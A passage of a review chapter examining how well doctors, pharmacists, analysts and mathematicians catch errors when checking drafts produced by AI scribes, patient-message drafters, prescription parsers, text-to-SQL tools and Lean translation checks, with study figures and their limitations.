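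*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), where they are the percentages of notes with at least one such error. Most of the improvement came before the doctor saw the text, so the figures don't show that doctors catch almost nine errors in ten.

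Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that 144 doctors at two American health organisations dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcript of each recording, replaying it at different speeds, and checked all three versions of the note against that transcript for errors. Two practising physicians judged which errors were clinically significant, meaning that they could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

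| | Software's text | After the transcriptionist | Signed by the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 138 (63.6%) | 32 (14.7%) | 17 (7.8%) |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Errors of all kinds | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |

Transcriptionists reduced the number of significant errors by 427, or 91%, and doctors then reduced it by another 20, about half of the remainder.

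This doesn't show that doctors are worse at checking than transcriptionists. Transcriptionists could listen to the recording, and many of the software's errors were obvious, such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy" for "serial high resolution anoscopy". Doctors received the errors that transcriptionists had missed. They also signed half of the notes more than 23 hours after the transcriptionist returned them, and one note after 146 days.

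The doctors' reduction of errors by half is also a net figure, so it doesn't exactly measure the share of errors they caught. A doctor who fixed 25 errors and introduced five would produce the same reduction as one who fixed 20 and introduced none. Doctors could have introduced errors, because they added information to 59 of the notes and deleted some from 37.

They did seem to concentrate on errors that mattered. The number of significant errors fell by 49% at this stage, while the number of all errors fell by only 29%. Errors in medication details fell from 15 to six, but errors in physical examination findings stayed at 15. The type of note made a difference too. Errors fell by 59% in notes from office visits, but by only 16% in discharge summaries and 19% in reports of operations. (The 59% uses a count of 128 errors before the doctors' review. Another table in the paper gives 239, which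 doesn't fit the overall total.)

Some doctors probably signed notes without reading them. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a conspicuous blank with question marks for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still had these blanks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant.

The true number of remaining errors may be somewhat higher than 21, because the researchers had the transcriptionist's version while they made their reference transcript and could have copied some of its mistakes. Errors were also hard to find, even for people with no other task. In a sample of 33 notes, two annotators marked 329 errors between them but agreed on the location of only 171, although most of the errors they didn't agree on were minor.

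O'Kane and colleagues cite the 7.8% in a discussion of clinicians reviewing drafts written by AI. Because there is usually no transcriptionist in that setting, the doctors' own reduction in faulty notes, from 32 to 17, is more relevant. Zhou and colleagues warn that errors may increase if hospitals leave all the editing to doctors who lack time for it. They cite an Australian study in which emergency doctors who edited their own dictation took 18% longer than they did with a keyboard and mouse, and their notes had 4.3 times as many errors.

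### Notes drafted from a recorded consultation

An ambient AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note from it. Speech recognition first produces a transcript that labels who said what. A large language model then selects what seems medically relevant and writes it up under headings such as the history of the illness and the treatment plan. The doctor edits the draft and signs it.

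An AI scribe selects what goes in the note, a choice doctors make themselves when they dictate, so its draft can be wrong even when the transcript is perfect. Its errors are also harder to notice than dictation errors, because the language model writes fluent medical prose. O'Kane and colleagues suggest that a fluent note with a serious error may get less scrutiny than a rough draft.

In one study they cite, the language model invented 1.47% of the sentences in its notes and left out 3.45% of the relevant content, measured in transcript sentences. The researchers rated 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions as major, meaning they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. That is about six or seven major inventions per 1,000 note sentences and six major omissions per 1,000 transcript sentences.

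*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis. Over two months in 2024, 31 doctors who had volunteered used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. They filled in a short questionnaire about 356 of the drafts, recording any errors and how much harm each could do if nobody corrected it.

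| Problem in the draft | Drafts affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18%) | no mention of a CT scan that the doctor had discussed |
| Invented content | 41 (11.5%) | a statement that the patient was taking methadone |
| Real content included wrongly | 33 (9.3%) | a spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | |

The examples for the second and third rows come from a general list of errors in the paper, so their classification here is a judgement. The doctors found no problems in 68% of the drafts. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they found an error they thought could cause serious harm.

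These figures describe the drafts, not the notes that the doctors eventually signed, and they include only the errors that the doctors noticed. The doctors checked drafts of their own consultations, typically about four hours afterwards, and Taylor's group did not compare the drafts with recordings. A doctor who had forgotten a remark or misread a dose would not have reported the error.

### Why an edit is not a caught error

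Taylor and colleagues also obtained figures from the scribe's vendor on how much doctors had changed 960 of the notes. Doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) exactly as the AI had written them. Technical problems prevented the vendor from supplying figures for the rest.

The 14.9% of notes left unedited doesn't show how many went unchecked. Doctors found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they assessed, so they could have left many more notes unedited and still corrected every error they knew about. Good drafts should lead to a low edit rate, like the high approval rate for paper orders, whether or not doctors read them.

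Heavy editing doesn't prove careful checking either. Suppose a 300-word draft gives the wrong dose of a drug. One doctor corrects only the dose, changing about 0.3% of the words. Another rewrites 60 words, or 20% of the draft, to suit their own style, but doesn't notice the wrong dose and signs the dangerous note.

In the pilot, ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their notes, compared with 8.3% for family doctors. Yet they gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they assessed. Only three of these specialists took part, but they evidently changed a lot in drafts where they saw no errors.

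Interviews with clinicians help explain why. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues asked 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, about their edits. Seventeen mentioned correcting inaccuracies, such as a spouse's transplant recorded in the patient's history, 25 mentioned meeting billing or legal requirements, and 26 mentioned making the note more professional or easier to review. One doctor writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling it out, as protection in case the patient turns out to have it. Such a change counts toward the edit rate even though the draft may have reflected the conversation accurately.

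In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), the same group (Guo, Hu and colleagues) compared drafts with final versions from 200 consultations and divided the changes into 713 short passages. An edit could belong to several categories.

| What the edit concerned | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
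| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |

Changes to terminology or style were less common. In one medication edit, a clinician clearly caught an error, changing "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID" (Keppra is an epilepsy drug, and BID means twice a day). Other edits added detail that the draft lacked but did not contradict, such as changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy". So clinicians do much more than polish the prose, but the percentages describe only what they changed. Any errors they missed, such as other wrong doses, would not appear in the table.

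If the 356 assessed drafts were typical, about 400 of the pilot's 7,545 drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm. About 40 of these errors would have remained in signed notes if the doctors caught 90% of them, and about 270 if they caught a third. The editing figures are consistent with either result. Researchers could find out how many errors doctors catch by comparing the draft and the signed note with the recording, as Zhou and colleagues did for dictation.

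Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking how many notes doctors edit heavily or not at all, because a change may mean that their vigilance has changed. Such a change could be worth investigating, but fewer edits alone would not show whether the scribe had improved or doctors had come to trust it more.

Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed 141 British GPs who used AI scribes in August 2025. Of these GPs, 32% said errors occurred often or always, and 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always. Like the controllers at Frankfurt, the GPs could report only the errors they had noticed.

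Time also limits checking. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. The most common workload in Blease's survey was 26 to 30 patients a day, which would mean about two hours of editing at that pace. GPs may be quicker with simple consultations, and 80% said the scribe reduced the time they spent on documentation. It is hard to tell how much of that saving came from faster writing and how much from checking less.

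### What a draft leaves out

Omissions were the most common problem in the Davis pilot. As with the delivery hour left off the paper order, the doctor has to remember the detail to notice that it's missing. Sorin and Klang (2026) make this point in their letter *AI Scribe Safety*, as do O'Kane and colleagues.

The dictation data only weakly support the idea that people overlook omissions more than other errors. Missing words rose from 35% of the errors in the software's text to 38% after transcriptionists had edited it and 41% in the signed notes. But when doctors reviewed the notes, missing words fell by 24% and added words by only 18%, so doctors were not especially bad at noticing gaps. One reason may be that dropping a word from a dictated sentence often leaves nonsense. Zhou and colleagues give the example "Long-term she should be discussed with her PCP", where the software had dropped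 "anticoagulation" (treatment to prevent blood clots). A language model would instead leave out the topic and write a grammatical paragraph about something else.

An omission can also turn into a false statement. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) had medical students act out consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient. The student playing the interpreter made 20 scripted mistakes. One commercial scribe carried 11 of them into its notes, and another carried 12.

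In one scene, the clinician asked about black stools (which can be a sign of internal bleeding) or bright red blood. The interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both scribes wrote that the patient had denied having either. A clinician who spoke no Spanish would remember asking about both and hearing "no", so they could not catch the error even by reviewing the note carefully.

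The reverse could also happen. The interpreter left out a parent's statement that a child was wheezing, but one of the scribes picked it up from the Spanish and included it. A clinician who had heard only the interpreter might reasonably think the AI had invented the wheezing and wrongly delete it. Rabotin and colleagues did not have clinicians review the notes, so they could not observe how often either mistake would get through. The experiment was also small and scripted, and it used scribes from August 2025.

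A clinician can look for omissions by reading the transcript and checking that each important point appears in the draft, but this takes time that the scribe is supposed to save. O'Kane and colleagues instead recommend reviewing the draft with a checklist of items such as the diagnosis, medication, units and consent. A checklist can remind a dentist to look for something that every note should contain, but it is less useful for a symptom that the patient mentioned in passing, which wouldn't be on the list. O'Kane and colleagues also suggest repeating key details aloud during the consultation, which gives the software a second chance to record them.

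### After the signature

Sorin and Klang argue that researchers should follow errors beyond the signed note. A wrong dose may be copied into a later note, included in the summary in a referral letter, or used as a source by another AI system. If shortness of breath is missing from the note, the next clinician may not know that the patient mentioned it. Repeated copies can also make an error look better supported, even though they all come from the same draft.

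These risks are plausible, since clinicians copied text between records long before AI scribes, but the letter does not measure how often they occur. In the dictation study, Zhou and colleagues searched later records for the blanks that doctors had left in signed notes and found no sign that the gaps had persisted. This is a little reassuring, but blanks are easy to notice, and a plausible wrong dose might last longer.

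Some errors can have effects before anyone signs the note. Other staff could read the dictated notes in the hospital's system before the doctor signed them, which in some cases took weeks or months. Early access may be worth the risk for an urgent note, but a hospital that measures only signed notes will miss any harm that occurs before signing.

### Replies to patients

The clearest measurement of how often clinicians catch errors comes from patient messaging. Patients of many American health systems can write to their doctor through an online portal, and some portals now use a language model to draft the doctor's reply. Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check these drafts in a 2025 simulation, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. PcMED Project summarises the study in *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated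 Responses*.

Twenty primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The researchers checked whether the doctors corrected these problems before "sending" the replies.

On average, doctors sent 66.6% of the faulty drafts without fixing the error, or about 53 of 80. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error in each of the four drafts, so the average isn't due to a single very difficult one. Only one doctor fixed all four.

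Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% agreed that they were safe to use, perhaps because the doctors had not noticed most of the errors.

A catch rate of about one-third is low, even compared with the paid volunteers who checked emission figures, but the doctors' task was harder. A reply to a patient may contain several pieces of advice, and judging them takes medical knowledge. Twenty doctors and four errors are too few to give a precise rate for other hospitals or other kinds of error. Some of the doctors might also have left out the same important advice if they had written the reply themselves. Measuring how much the AI contributed would require a comparison group of doctors working without drafts.

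Errors were also common in the simulation, affecting more than a fifth of the drafts. If rare errors are harder to catch, as the visual search experiments suggest, doctors using a better system might miss a larger share. But doctors might also be more careful with their own patients.

Doctors have often ignored the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes three trials in live systems where staff initially used 12% to 20% of the drafts. In one of these trials, staff used only 2.6% of drafts with few or no changes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) likewise found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them.

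As with notes, doctors can edit drafts often and still catch few of the errors. Discarding a draft removes any errors in it, so the overall risk to patients depends on how often doctors use the drafts as well as on how well they check them. If doctors use drafts more often because the drafts become more convenient, more errors could reach patients even if the drafts also become somewhat more accurate.

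Hu and colleagues also describe a simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of the AI's drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death.

Checking can also use up the time that drafts save. In another trial in their review, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors at a large rural health system. The researchers concluded that editing a draft may take a doctor longer than writing the reply. A health system that expects drafts to save time may therefore be relying on doctors not to check them very thoroughly.

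### From a written direction to dose, route and frequency

A prescription is closer to the paper order than a note is, because pharmacy software needs its contents in separate fields. One of the dictated directions in Zhou's study, for an opioid painkiller, was "Oxycodone 5 mg oral q4h PRN for pain". To parse this direction, software has to divide it into parts, expand the abbreviations and decide what each part describes.

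| Words | Field | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Oxycodone | Drug | oxycodone |
| 5 mg | Dose | 5 milligrams each time |
| oral | Route | by mouth |
| q4h | Frequency | every four hours |
| PRN | Condition | only when needed |
| for pain | Reason | pain |

The software must then match the dose to the product on the shelf. A 5 mg dose is one tablet if the pharmacy stocks 5 mg tablets, but half a tablet if it stocks 10 mg tablets. Finally, the software puts the parts back together as a label instruction, "Take 1 tablet by mouth every 4 hours as needed for pain". A pharmacist compares this with the original direction before the medicine goes out.

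Each stage can introduce an error. The software might read "q4h" (every four hours, or up to six times a day) as four times a day. It might also copy the 5 from "5 mg" as the number of tablets, which would make the dose five times too large. A simple rule could flag some impossible instructions, like the pump of Keppra, because the drug doesn't come in that form. Other mistakes are plausible, as when the speech software in Zhou's study once turned "Rapamune 4 mg" (a drug that suppresses the immune system) into "Verapamil 4 mg" (a heart drug).

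The error in the oxycodone direction was less obvious. The software dropped "PRN" (as needed), the transcriptionist did not restore it, and the doctor signed the note without it. The dose, route and frequency were still correct, so someone who checked only those three would have approved the direction. But a patient who followed it literally would take the drug every four hours regardless of pain, for a total of six doses, or 30 mg of an opioid, every day. With a separate field for the condition, the operator would at least have a chance to notice that it was empty.

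### Near misses at an online pharmacy

Amazon Pharmacy built a system called MEDIC for this kind of conversion. In *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained an early language model on 1,000 expert-annotated directions to pick out the core parts of a direction, such as the dose and frequency. MEDIC then assembled those parts into a complete instruction. Language models have improved a great deal since, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the way the team measured them is still instructive.

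The main measure in the MEDIC study was the near miss, an error that someone catches and corrects before it reaches the patient. In a test on 1,200 prescriptions, two other systems based on language models had about 1.5 and 4.4 times as many near misses as MEDIC. When the pharmacy used MEDIC in its daily work, near misses fell by 33%.

The 33% fall in near misses was probably an improvement. But near misses in daily work, like complaints about misprinted ballots, depend on both the number of errors and the share that people catch. They can fall because the software makes fewer mistakes or because people catch fewer of them. The invented figures below show how either change could produce the same fall.

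| | Before | Better software | Less careful checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong directions | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| Caught (near misses) | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Reach patients | 10 | 7 | 40 |

The separate test suggests that MEDIC's directions were relatively accurate, which makes the first explanation more likely. It doesn't show whether pharmacists checked them as carefully as before. Testing that would require planting errors in the directions, as Biro and colleagues did in their messages. A pharmacy with a target for reducing near misses should be particularly careful, since its staff could meet the target by checking less closely.

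### When the software checks the prescription

Language models can also review prescriptions that a person has written. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026) reports that national standards in China make pharmacists mainly responsible for this review. They have to consider whether the dose is right and whether the drug suits the condition and interacts with other drugs. The number of prescriptions keeps growing.

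The same paper summarises an experiment by Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*. Clinicians working with a language model detected significantly more medication errors than either did alone. This is encouraging, and the arrangement has an advantage over approving an AI's draft. The prescription exists before the model sees it, so the model and the clinician can each notice what the other missed.

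A pharmacist might catch more errors overall with the model's help, yet approve a dangerous prescription that they would have questioned if the model had not passed it. The overall detection rate could hide this problem, as the overall scores did in Skitka's flight simulation. To detect it, a study has to report separately how often pharmacists catch the errors that the model misses, and compare that with how often they catch the same errors without the model.

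## Plain-language requests translated into formal logic or database queries

Some parsers turn a request into a logical formula or code. A pharmacist comparing "Take 1 tablet" with "5 mg" can read both, but an operator checking a formula or code has to understand its language first. Even then, the operator has to imagine the events a formula permits, including ones the requester never considered, because the formula does not list them. People checking emission figures had similar trouble with values that broke a rule, but they had to apply the rules to only one value.

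### One sentence, two formulas

Suppose a customer tells the paper supplier, "Keep the boxes in the warehouse until Leeds confirms." Engineers use temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing sequences of events, to specify what a robot or program must do. In linear temporal logic (LTL), one of the simplest of these languages, G(*x*) means that *x* is always true, and *x* U *y* means that *y* eventually becomes true and *x* stays true until then.

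Let *hold* mean that the boxes are in the warehouse, and *confirm* that Leeds confirms. The customer's sentence then has two readings.

| Reading | Formula |
|---|---|
| Leeds will confirm, and the boxes stay until then | *hold* U *confirm* |
| The boxes stay until Leeds confirms, which may never happen | (*hold* U *confirm*) or G(*hold*) |

If the boxes stay in the warehouse and Leeds confirms on Wednesday, both formulas are true. If Leeds never replies and the boxes stay there forever, only the second is true. The customer probably meant the second, since the supplier can't make Leeds answer, and software enforcing the first would treat Leeds's silence as a violation.

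Neither formula requires the boxes to leave after Leeds confirms. A clerk who approved either one believing it would release the boxes would have missed this omission. Translating the formula back into English might not help, because *hold* U *confirm* naturally translates to the customer's original sentence.

### Misreading "until" and "always"

People do misread "until" in these ways. For *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues tested students in an applied logic course and researchers who had encountered linear temporal logic (LTL) before. Two team members had attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker explained LTL incorrectly, and neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience seemed to notice.

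Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The table shows the share of answers that were wrong.

| Task | 57 students, 2021 | 29 researchers, 2021 | 11 students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

About half of the 2021 students thought that *x* U *y* could be true even if *y* never happened, which confuses the first warehouse formula with the second. Others thought that *x* had to stop being true when *y* began, which is the same assumption the clerk makes in expecting the boxes to leave.

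When participants wrote formulas, their most common mistake was leaving out "always". Without it, a formula for "if the red light is on, the green light is on" applies only to the first moment. In other cases the English was ambiguous. Greenman and colleagues intended "Blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light is on now or later, but some students wrote a formula in which the light had to be off first. The researchers classed this as a reasonable variant.

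Reading formulas was easier than writing them, which gives some support to having software write the formula and a person check it. But researchers still misread about one short formula in seven. The true rate may be higher, because "red is on until green is on" has more than one meaning, and someone who translates "Red U Green" that way could still have the wrong one in mind.

### Does the specification do what was intended?

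An operator can read every symbol correctly and still approve a specification that permits a bad outcome. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people notice such flaws. The title stands for signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can also express numerical limits and time intervals. The researchers recruited 62 adults, some from a pool of general-public volunteers and others from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and verify systems.

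Each participant judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60, in a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case showed the starting positions and a specification for the blue team's movements. Participants decided whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether no plan could meet it, or whether some plan could meet it and still lose. They saw the specifications as raw formulas, indented English text and decision trees. They earned $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best scorers earned a further $25.

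On average, participants got 45% of the cases right. Guessing among the three answers would have scored 33%. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who approved every one without reading it would have averaged about 50%.

Participants tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that some participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. To approve a specification safely, they had to rule out every losing plan, which takes much more work.

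However, the 45% is not a catch rate, because the scoring counted rejecting a bad specification for the wrong reason as an error. For example, a participant might have thought that no plan could meet the specification when a losing plan could. In practice, that specification would still have gone back for correction.

Presentation format had no detectable effect on accuracy, although participants preferred the English text. That text had no symbols to misread, so unfamiliar notation cannot be the whole problem. Longer and more deeply nested specifications were not reliably harder, but the longest had only 49 symbols, far fewer than a specification for a real robot would need.

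Participants were almost equally confident when they were right and when they were wrong. The 13 who knew formal methods well were very confident in both cases. An employer who requested a second review only when operators felt unsure would therefore miss many of the errors. Familiarity with formal methods correlated modestly with higher scores (0.28).

The game was new to everyone, whereas engineers checking their own system would understand it better and might be more careful if a mistake could destroy a robot. But there was little evidence that people could interpret formal specifications. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed they could, and none had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

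### Database queries that run and return the wrong answer

More people will encounter this problem with databases than with robot specifications. SQL is the standard language for retrieving data from tables, and language models can now translate questions into it. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) studied 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL. Ten wrote queries by hand, and the other ten used a commercial tool built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which drafted queries they could edit before running.

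One of the 12 questions was "How many authors are named Adam?" Four of the ten people with the tool submitted a query containing the condition `LIKE '%Adam%'`. The percent signs stand for any characters, so the query also counted Abigail Adams and Douglas Adams. It returned 39 authors instead of 21, and nothing about 39 looks wrong.

People with the tool answered 46% of the questions correctly, and people writing queries by hand answered 64%. The sample was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.08). The tool had also timed out on 11 of the 12 tasks for one participant, and without that person the tool group's figure was 50%. The tool cut the time per query by 31%, so both groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour (4.6 with the tool and 4.2 by hand).

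This study compares the whole sign-off process with manual entry, as the Vienna radar trial did, and here manual entry did better. The study can't provide a catch rate because the researchers did not record the model's first draft of each query. Of the tool group's 65 wrong queries, 34 ran normally and returned a plausible result, as did 26 of the 43 wrong queries written by hand, so people also miss such errors in their own queries. The questions came with hints about which columns to use, and vaguer questions might have produced a different gap between the groups.

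Newer models write better SQL and can help people debug it. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in initial tests that their chosen models were already good at debugging. Their 16 participants trusted the model but varied widely in how much work they gave it. Some withheld context to keep it in a limited role, such as a sounding board.

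### Explanations, diagrams and chat

A natural remedy is to explain the query to the person checking it. In a 2023 study, Ning and colleagues tested three ways of doing this. Twenty-six people, from novices to experienced SQL users, each spent 45 minutes correcting queries that language models had got wrong. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) appears to describe the same experiment at greater length.

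The software randomly assigned one of four methods to each query. Participants either edited the SQL directly or had one of three aids. The first broke the query into steps, explained each step in English and showed its result on sample data. The second drew a diagram of the query, and the third was a chatbot that asked questions and revised the query.

| Method | Queries repaired correctly | Average time for correct repairs | People who ranked it most useful |
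|---|---|---|---|
| Direct editing | 55% | 110 seconds | 7 |
| Step-by-step explanation and sample results | 56% | 111 seconds | 13 |
| Diagram | 60% | 116 seconds | 5 |
| Chatbot | 53% | 129 seconds | 1 |

None of the differences in accuracy or overall time was statistically significant. Half of the participants liked the step-by-step explanations best, but they repaired almost exactly as many queries without them. Participants did better on self-contained errors, such as a wrong value (61% repaired), than on errors in choosing tables (47%), where one correction can require others.

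The experiment measured repair, which requires both noticing an error and fixing it. Its percentages therefore correspond to *d·c* in the residual-error formula, and *d* and *c* cannot be separated. Most participants thought the step-by-step display helped them find mistakes, but half thought it was no use for fixing them. Its menus let them replace a table or column name but not add a missing clause. With a better editing tool, they might have fixed more of the errors they noticed. Because every query was wrong, the results do not show whether explanations would make people spoil correct ones.

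The comparison could also hide a benefit of the aids, because the researchers counted a query as direct editing when the participant ignored an available aid. Experts used the step-by-step display for 53% of the queries that offered it, and novices for 86%. The direct-editing results therefore probably contain more work by experts, which would make direct editing look better than it is.

Tools that let people edit the explanation itself have done better in their developers' tests. With STEPS, a user who sees a wrong step rewrites it in English, and the software changes the matching part of the query. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023) reports that STEPS outperformed three other interactive tools, although real users did less well than a simulated user who always knew which step was wrong. SQLucid, a later tool from the same group, also highlights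 how each part of the request relates to the query. In a 30-person test that Ipeirotis and Zheng describe, SQLucid users completed 85% of tasks correctly, compared with 67% for a step-by-step display and 56% for a chatbot. Ning's group modelled their aids on those two rival systems. The results are promising, but the reported comparisons are with other tools, so they don't establish how much SQLucid or STEPS improves on editing the SQL directly.

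Explanations can also make people trust a wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI. When the AI explained its answers, people relied on them more, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The experiment didn't involve SQL, but it suggests that software should generate its explanation from the query rather than from the user's request. An explanation based on the request may describe what the user wanted and leave out what the query does.

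### Checking machine-written mathematics

Mathematicians have the same problem when AI translates theorems into Lean, a programming language in which software can verify proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the textbook. In *Beyond LLM Judge* (October 2026), Mei and Douglas describe three checks they developed while translating an online reference work on mathematical functions.

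The first check uses language models. One model compares the Lean statement with the source. Another translates the statement back into English without seeing any comments in the code, and a judge compares that translation with the source. In the second check, software picks numerical values, puts them into the statement and calculates whether it holds. The third check looks for vacuous statements, which are true only because nothing meets their conditions. For example, any rule about orders that are "both delivered and undelivered" is true, because no such order exists. To find these statements, software replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and tests whether the proof still works.

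In one case, the source ordered numbers by absolute value, but the Lean version ordered them by a different quantity. This made the Lean version's assumptions contradict each other, so any conclusion would have followed from them. Every language-model check accepted the statement, and only the vacuity check caught the error.

The numerical check caught a different kind of error, in which the source itself was false. According to one theorem, a single constant *C* would limit the error of a series approximation, however many terms the series had. For the function *e^z*, with the first two terms, the claim becomes |*z*| ≤ *C*|*z*|². When *z* is 0.01, *C* has to be at least 100, and when *z* is 0.001, at least 1,000, so no constant works for every *z*. The Lean translation was faithful, so an operator who only compared it with the source should have approved it.

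Mei and Douglas compared the three checks combined against a single judgement by GPT-5.5. The table uses the original labels of three collections of statements.

| Collection | Wrong statements accepted: GPT-5.5 alone | Wrong statements accepted: three checks | Correct statements flagged: GPT-5.5 alone | Correct statements flagged: three checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical functions | 28 of 289 | 5 of 289 | 17.6% | 45.1% |
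| Beyond Compilation (graduate mathematics) | 10 of 106 | 3 of 106 | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| ProofNet (undergraduate mathematics) | 26 of 204 | 14 of 204 | 8.0% | 14.7% |

The combined checks missed fewer errors but raised about two to three times as many apparent false alarms. The first row probably overstates how well they catch errors, because 76 of its wrong statements came from a log of errors that the numerical or vacuity check had already found.

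Some of the apparent false alarms were real errors, however. In Beyond Compilation, the numerical check flagged 41 statements labelled correct, and expert review found defects in all of them, mostly in the source. The "correct" label meant that an earlier AI judge had given the translation a high score, so this is not strong evidence that human reviewers miss such defects. After review, 35 of the 195 statements that at least one of the three checks had flagged in this collection were false alarms.

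The numerical check did less well on RLM25, a collection of about 620 statements from research projects. The collection has no labels, so Mei and Douglas treated every statement as correct. The check flagged 12, and they report that eight had real defects, but their table lists seven defects and four false alarms, leaving one unexplained. The false alarms came from mistakes in matching the projects' functions to those in the numerical software. Language models flagged 367 statements in RLM25, and experts found 205 defects and 143 false alarms.

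When the numerical check flags an error, it is usually right, but it can test only some statements. It cannot handle most limits or infinite sums, and it may miss an error that affects only a few values. The language models can check every statement but give reviewers many more false alarms. Mei and Douglas did not measure how many of the defects experts would have found without the flags.

### Judging examples instead of formulas

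The numerical check replaces a hard question about all values with an easy one about a particular value. People might also find it easier to check a formula by considering a particular case. A clerk who cannot read the formula *hold* U *confirm* can still answer the question, "If Leeds never replies, is it all right for the boxes to stay?"

Zhong, Snell and colleagues tested this idea with SQL in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022). In one example, the request is for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A plausible but wrong query lists the first names of dog owners and of cat owners, then keeps any name on both lists. Their software looks for a tiny database on which the candidate queries give different results. Here, that database could contain Alice Jones, who has a dog, and Alice Smith, who has a cat. The wrong query returns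 "Alice" and the right one returns nobody. A person can choose the right result without seeing either query.

The software then updates the probability that each query is right. Suppose it starts by giving the wrong query a 60% chance and the right one 40%, and people choose the right result 80% of the time. After one person chooses "nobody", the right query's probability is

(0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 73%

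If a second person independently agrees, it rises to 91%. If every student in the database had a different first name, both queries would give the same result, so the answer would change nothing.

Eleven university students with no SQL experience judged results for 240 requests, on databases that averaged about eight records. They chose the right result 72% of the time. Their combined answers selected a correct query for 75% of requests, the same score as the database experts who had originally written queries for those requests. The first choice of Codex, the early code-writing model that supplied the candidate queries, was correct for 59%.

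This is good evidence that people can improve a parser's output without reading the SQL. It does not show that they are as good as experts, because the experts had no model to suggest queries and had sometimes chosen simpler ones on purpose. Two of the researchers also used the same software to produce the answer key, correcting 61 of the experts' queries, although the original dataset's corresponding author endorsed the corrections. Nobody in the study checked the SQL directly, so the study doesn't compare checking examples with checking the queries themselves.

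Greenman and colleagues come closer to that comparison, because they also asked participants whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. They identified misconceptions in about 12% of the 2021 students' answers and 3% of the researchers', well below the error rates for translating formulas into English. But these were yes-or-no questions, so a participant who misunderstood the formula could still guess right.

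The lack of improvement in Ning's experiment suggests that examples need careful selection. The step-by-step display showed results on sample data, but nobody had chosen the data to expose the error. The "Adam" query has the same problem, because no one can judge whether a count of 39 from the full database is correct. In a table containing only Adam Smith and Abigail Adams, the wrong query would return two, and the mistake would be obvious.

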